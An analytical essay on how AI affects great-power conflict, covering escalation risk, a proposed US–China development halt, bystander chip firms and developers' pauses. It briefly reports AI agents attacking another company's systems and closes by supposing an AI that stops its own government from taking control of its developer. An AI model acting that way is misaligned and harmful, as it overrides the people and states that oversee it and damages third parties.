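Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 60 wars a year, 10% draw in great powers, 2% of those escalate towards a direct war between them, and the powers defuse 90% of the escalations. The annual risk of a direct war is then 60 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.012, or about 1.2%. If AI shortened the time for decisions so much that the powers defused only 80%, the risk would double to 2.4%. Because the powers normally defuse most crises, a small drop in their success rate means a large proportional rise in failures.

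During the Cold War, no proxy war became a war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to good and sometimes lucky management, which depended on direct communication and on leaders having hours to decide. They expect AI to weaken some of these protections, though it could also provide better tools for managing crises. They judge only whether AI raises or lowers the risk of such escalation, and do not estimate the size of that risk or the risk of a great-power war that starts in other ways.

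Copeland's theory barely addresses this danger, because such a war can start without anyone deciding that it is better to fight now than later. But a great power that fears decline may see a smaller state's war as an opportunity and escalate where it would otherwise have held back, much as German leaders used the crisis between Austria-Hungary and Serbia in 1914. Allies can therefore make a preventive war more likely by providing the occasion for it, even though their readiness to join makes it less attractive.

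### Outsiders and an agreed halt

The United States and China could avoid a war over AI by agreeing to stop developing it beyond a certain point. But if only those two stopped, other states could catch up, and both would lose relative power. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would fail in a couple of years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods.

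The result is similar for compute. If American and Chinese compute stopped growing while everyone else's kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the bystanders together would match the United States in about 14 months. A single state that began with 3% would need about two years and eight months. These estimates are rough because catching up also takes researchers and good algorithms, and the leaders could keep buying chips during a halt on development.

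An Executive Council led by the United States and China would govern the draft agreement and could add other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together. At half its peak speed, a cluster of 16 would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas a thousand such chips could do it in about 12 days. A state could therefore break the agreement with a tiny fraction of the 3 million H100-equivalents now outside the two leading countries.

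States that joined the coalition would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused would face export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs, then sanctions, and if necessary the coalition would disrupt their AI projects. Scher and colleagues believe that a sufficiently worried coalition led by the United States and China could persuade or suppress any other developer.

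This is more plausible after an agreement to stop than after a war, because a war would weaken the two leaders and leave them no reason to cooperate. They would still need the help of some bystanders. Export controls on chipmaking work only if Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea apply them, so these states could demand large concessions for taking part. Russia would be harder to deal with, since it could answer an attack on its data centres with nuclear weapons. But it has little compute today, which leaves time to bring it into the agreement. The same is true of India, France and Britain, though France and Britain have closer ties to Washington.

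Other states may also doubt that a halt is meant to protect them. An agreement that leaves the United States and China ahead, and lets them decide what everyone else may build, could look like joint rule by two powers. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft agreement has drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead and the risk of leaking secrets to inspectors, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. A government that doubted others would comply would have the familiar reason to move first, because if the halt collapsed in two years, it would be weaker relative to every state that had carried on.

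## Bystander firms in a US–China conflict over AI

Bystander states matter in a conflict over AI mostly because of their firms. The Netherlands matters because of ASML, which makes lithography machines, and Taiwan because of TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Some firms clearly gain when two states quarrel, as bystander powers do in Copeland's theory. It is much less clear that any government would hold back from a conflict because a firm might profit from it.

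### Sales that a conflict closes to others

Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market for AI chips before the US export controls, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang (Los Angeles Times, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). The research firm IDC put Nvidia's share at 55% for 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*) and at 34% for the first half of 2026.

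IDC's newer figures, reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026), show roughly who replaced Nvidia. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in those six months, about 530,000 (44%) fewer than a year earlier. Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000, which made up for about half of Nvidia's decline. Smaller suppliers, most of them Chinese, more than made up for the rest. The figures imply that total shipments rose by about 5%.

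Other estimates of Nvidia's share are lower. The brokerage Bernstein put it at 40% in 2025 and forecast 8% for 2026, and Huang has said that it fell to zero. IDC counts chips and did not specify which Nvidia products it included or whether it counted smuggled ones. Despite these differences, the estimates show Nvidia losing share and Huawei gaining it.

Counting chips overstates how well Huawei has replaced Nvidia. Nvidia's H200, though not its newest chip, has capabilities that Chinese chips still lack, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. Buyers would hardly pay that if Huawei's chips were as good and easy to get. Huawei also depends on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which cannot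 make enough chips for it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise by $4.5 billion in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's sales to China in the year to January 2025.

Beijing is partly responsible for Huawei's gains. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, about 600,000 of the chips piled up in Hong Kong because Chinese officials would not approve large imports. The officials want China to rely less on American technology, even though Chinese companies want the chips.

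Huawei is not a bystander either, since it is a Chinese company. When it takes sales from Nvidia, the United States loses ground to China, not to a third party. American officials may see this as a reason to doubt their export controls, but it is unrelated to the fear Copeland describes, that powers that stay out of a war will gain from it.

Chip-equipment makers outside the United States and China are bystanders in this conflict. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* examined the five companies that make 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment. Three are American (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. In 2024 the American companies sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese firms that were already on US restricted lists, about $1 billion (56%) less than in 2022. ASML and Tokyo Electron sold such firms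 $4.2 billion, at least $2.8 billion more than in 2022 (more than three times as much).

The committee wants stricter controls on foreign toolmakers, but its figures probably overstate the foreign gain. ASML accounted for $3 billion of the $4.2 billion gain, and no American company competes with it in lithography machines, its main product. The restricted lists also grew over the period, and each time Washington added a company, that company's ordinary purchases started to count as sales to a restricted firm.

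A different count in the same report shows almost no gap between the American and foreign toolmakers. Companies on the restricted lists by February 2025, regardless of when they were added, provided 20% of the 2024 revenue of two American toolmakers and 19% of the revenue of ASML and Tokyo Electron. The American toolmakers were selling to Chinese companies that Washington had not yet restricted. Lam, for example, may have shifted $900 million of sales away from restricted customers in 2024, while selling $2 billion more to others that Washington restricted soon afterwards.

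All five toolmakers profited from the prospect of tighter rules. Chinese spending on their products rose 66% between 2022 and 2024, to $38 billion, probably in part because buyers were stocking up. Chinese orders for one of ASML's older lithography machines nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while restrictions cut orders for newer models to zero.

The foreign toolmakers cannot count on keeping these gains. The United States claims the right to control foreign-made equipment that contains chips produced with American technology. It currently exempts Japan and the Netherlands, but the committee recommends using this power if they do not match American controls.

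Chinese competitors are a slower threat. Their share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'* (2026) that cutting China off would further motivate it to build its own lithography machines, though it has a very long way to go.

### Suppliers that both sides need

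The main suppliers could survive an end to trade with China. TSMC earned 9% of its revenue in China and 74% in North America in the last quarter of 2025, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). China is more important to ASML, which made 23% of its equipment sales there in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter* (2026). But ASML expects demand to exceed what it can produce in 2027 and 2028, so it could probably sell most of those machines elsewhere.

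SK Hynix and Samsung, the South Korean companies that make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, have more to lose. Both own large plants in China that make other kinds of memory. Beijing could seize these plants, and Washington could block shipments of the equipment they need.

A war over Taiwan would be much worse, above all for TSMC, which made a record profit of about $54 billion in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, and they need a steady supply of chemicals, spare parts and technical help from Japan, Europe and the United States. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that this dependence would make the plants inoperable for an invader. TSMC's factories in Arizona would probably survive, and their chips would sell for very high prices, but those factories account for only a small part of the company's capacity.

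Samsung looks like the company most likely to gain if a war stopped TSMC's plants in Taiwan, because it is one of the few others that can make advanced processors. TSMC earns 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue, according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*, and its customers would compete for Samsung's production lines.

The war scenario in the same article does not support this hope, since semiconductors account for 15.5 points of South Korea's 23% loss of output. A likely reason is that memory is useful only alongside a processor. SK Hynix's most profitable memory goes into AI chips that TSMC makes, so without TSMC it would lose much of its market. Samsung's memory business has the same problem, and its gains on processors might not make up for the loss. The 2018–19 trade war divided third countries in much the same way.

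ASML has the best chance of gaining from a war. Its sales would fall at first, because Taiwan, South Korea and China buy 86% of its equipment, but everyone would then need its machines to build new chip plants. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML sold 17 of its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. If a war destroyed 150 of them (an invented number), replacing them at that rate would take more than two years. Like the United States in the First World War, ASML would be far from the fighting and make what others need, though its customers might be too poor to pay.

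### Developers outside the two countries

Mistral, a French company, is the best-known AI developer outside the United States and China. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls it Europe's only real AI company and notes that its most advanced model ranked 114th on a public leaderboard in June. Such rankings somewhat exaggerate how far Mistral trails, because the leading companies each have many models on the list. Investors seem more hopeful, as the value of ASML's stake in Mistral rose by about €510 million in a single quarter.

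Open-weight models are much closer to the frontier. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the top score of 58 on its index. Xiaomi said that its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, ahead of two other Chinese models. Index points do not convert easily into months, but Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. However, Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so a conflict that damaged the leaders would probably damage those companies too.

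Even heavy damage to the leaders would not let a company like Mistral catch up. At the current growth rate of world AI compute, losing half of its data centres would set a leader back seven months, while a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is almost two years behind. Mistral also uses American chips, which the US government would want for its own companies in a war.

Firms that run other companies' open-weight models might do better. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, with up to a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At one byte each, they would just about fit in the memory of one server with eight H200 chips. A company in any country could therefore gain customers by selling services based on V4 while the leaders rebuilt, though this would not enable it to train a better model.

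Even an open model can draw its users towards one side. DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to V4 so that the model would run well on Huawei's chips. V4 also runs on Nvidia's chips, but over time, users of Chinese models might find Huawei's more convenient.

### Rivals of a firm that pauses

A developer that stops work while its competitors continue loses ground much as an exhausted victor does, although nobody has attacked it. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but a new version of its safety policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

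The condition for a firm to pause resembles Copeland's condition for war. Others would overtake a firm that paused without a marked lead, just as they would overtake a state that fought without one. A developer three months ahead of its closest competitor can pause for three months without falling behind, however many competitors it has.

The number of competitors does matter if a firm will pause only when all the others do. Ferguson puts the number of companies in the race at around five, perhaps only two and at most a dozen. If each of a firm's competitors would join a pause with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, all of them would join 80% of the time in a race between two companies, 41% of the time with five and 9% with twelve. Adding firms therefore makes restraint less likely, whereas in Copeland's theory adding great powers discourages war.

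OpenAI slowed its AI development several times in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents attacked another company's systems. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused the training of its latest models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. On 7 September its best model and Anthropic's both scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index. By the end of the month Anthropic's newest model scored 58.

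That is consistent with rivals gaining from a pause, but it is weak evidence. Anthropic must have done most of the work on Claude Opus 5.5 before OpenAI's September pause, and it had also paused some of its own training for several weeks in the summer.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both men said they wanted a slower pace, but neither company promised to slow down alone. A company loses little ground by admitting evaluators but could lose a lot by slowing down alone. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a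 whole did not need to slow down.

Ferguson cites Andy Hall's conditions for effective self-regulation, which include expert assessment, penalties for staying out, enough members to prevent free-riding, and an outside authority to back it up. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined an industry safety body. But most of those utilities served separate regions, so a careful one did not lose customers to a careless one, whereas AI developers sell to the same customers. An agreement among AI developers to slow down might also break American antitrust law unless the government approved it.

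If American firms agreed among themselves to stop, Chinese developers could still carry on, so firms cannot solve the problem without something like an agreed halt between states. Ferguson argues that if the United States and China agreed on AI arms control, American companies would be under less pressure to compete ruthlessly.

### Whether firms count as powers

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies are powers in their own right. They build and run the digital spaces that societies depend on, and they set the rules there, often with little government control. The war in Ukraine gives his argument some support. SpaceX's Starlink satellites carried much of the Ukrainian army's communications, and in 2022 Elon Musk, who controls the company, refused to extend coverage for an attack on Russian ships near Crimea. *Understanding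 change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI could give corporations and wealthy individuals still more influence. It adds that Washington and Beijing both still act as if states were what mattered.

Stephen Walt, a realist, replied to Bremmer in 2021 that states keep the decisive advantages. They control territory and armed forces, and they can tax, regulate or break up companies. Governments have often used this power over firms in times of conflict. In August 1914 Britain seized two battleships that British shipyards had been building for the Ottoman Empire, and Ottoman anger helped bring the empire into the war on Germany's side. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and some carmakers had to cut production. In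 June 2026 Washington briefly banned foreign access to Anthropic's best models.

States can also take a share of what firms gain. Denmark and Sweden, both neutral in the First World War, introduced special taxes on wartime profits in 1915. Danes called the men who got rich selling canned meat to the German army "goulash barons". When the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, it demanded 25% of the revenue. A government can also use a firm's strength to benefit the whole country. Focus Taiwan mentions foreign press reports from January 2026 that Taiwan had negotiated a cut in the basic American tariff on its goods from 20% to 15%, in return for more TSMC plants in the United States.

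Firms also usually have different aims from states. ASML's shareholders will never have to fight TSMC. They profit from its growth because TSMC buys more of ASML's machines. Only competitors such as Nvidia and Huawei need to worry about relative position.

What a firm might gain from a war therefore gives an attacker little reason to hold back. A country exhausted by war might have to pay whatever Samsung asked for chips, but Samsung could not invade it or dictate its laws. The attacker should worry about firms mainly because they strengthen their home states, which can tax them, direct their sales or take over their plants.

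Even taking over a firm has limits, because some firms depend on several countries. Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany is ASML's only supplier of lenses and mirrors, and ASML has said it could not stay in business for long without Zeiss. A Dutch government that took over ASML would still need German cooperation and American parts. This dependence makes it harder for one state to use such a firm and easier for any of several states to stop its production.

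Bremmer's later *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025) puts more weight on the mixing of company and state power. The strongest case for treating a firm as a separate power is a developer whose AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, since the developer would have the AI before its government did. But the developer's data centres would stand on some state's territory and use that state's electricity, and police could enter them. The developer could act as a great power only if its AI could stop the developer's government from taking control.
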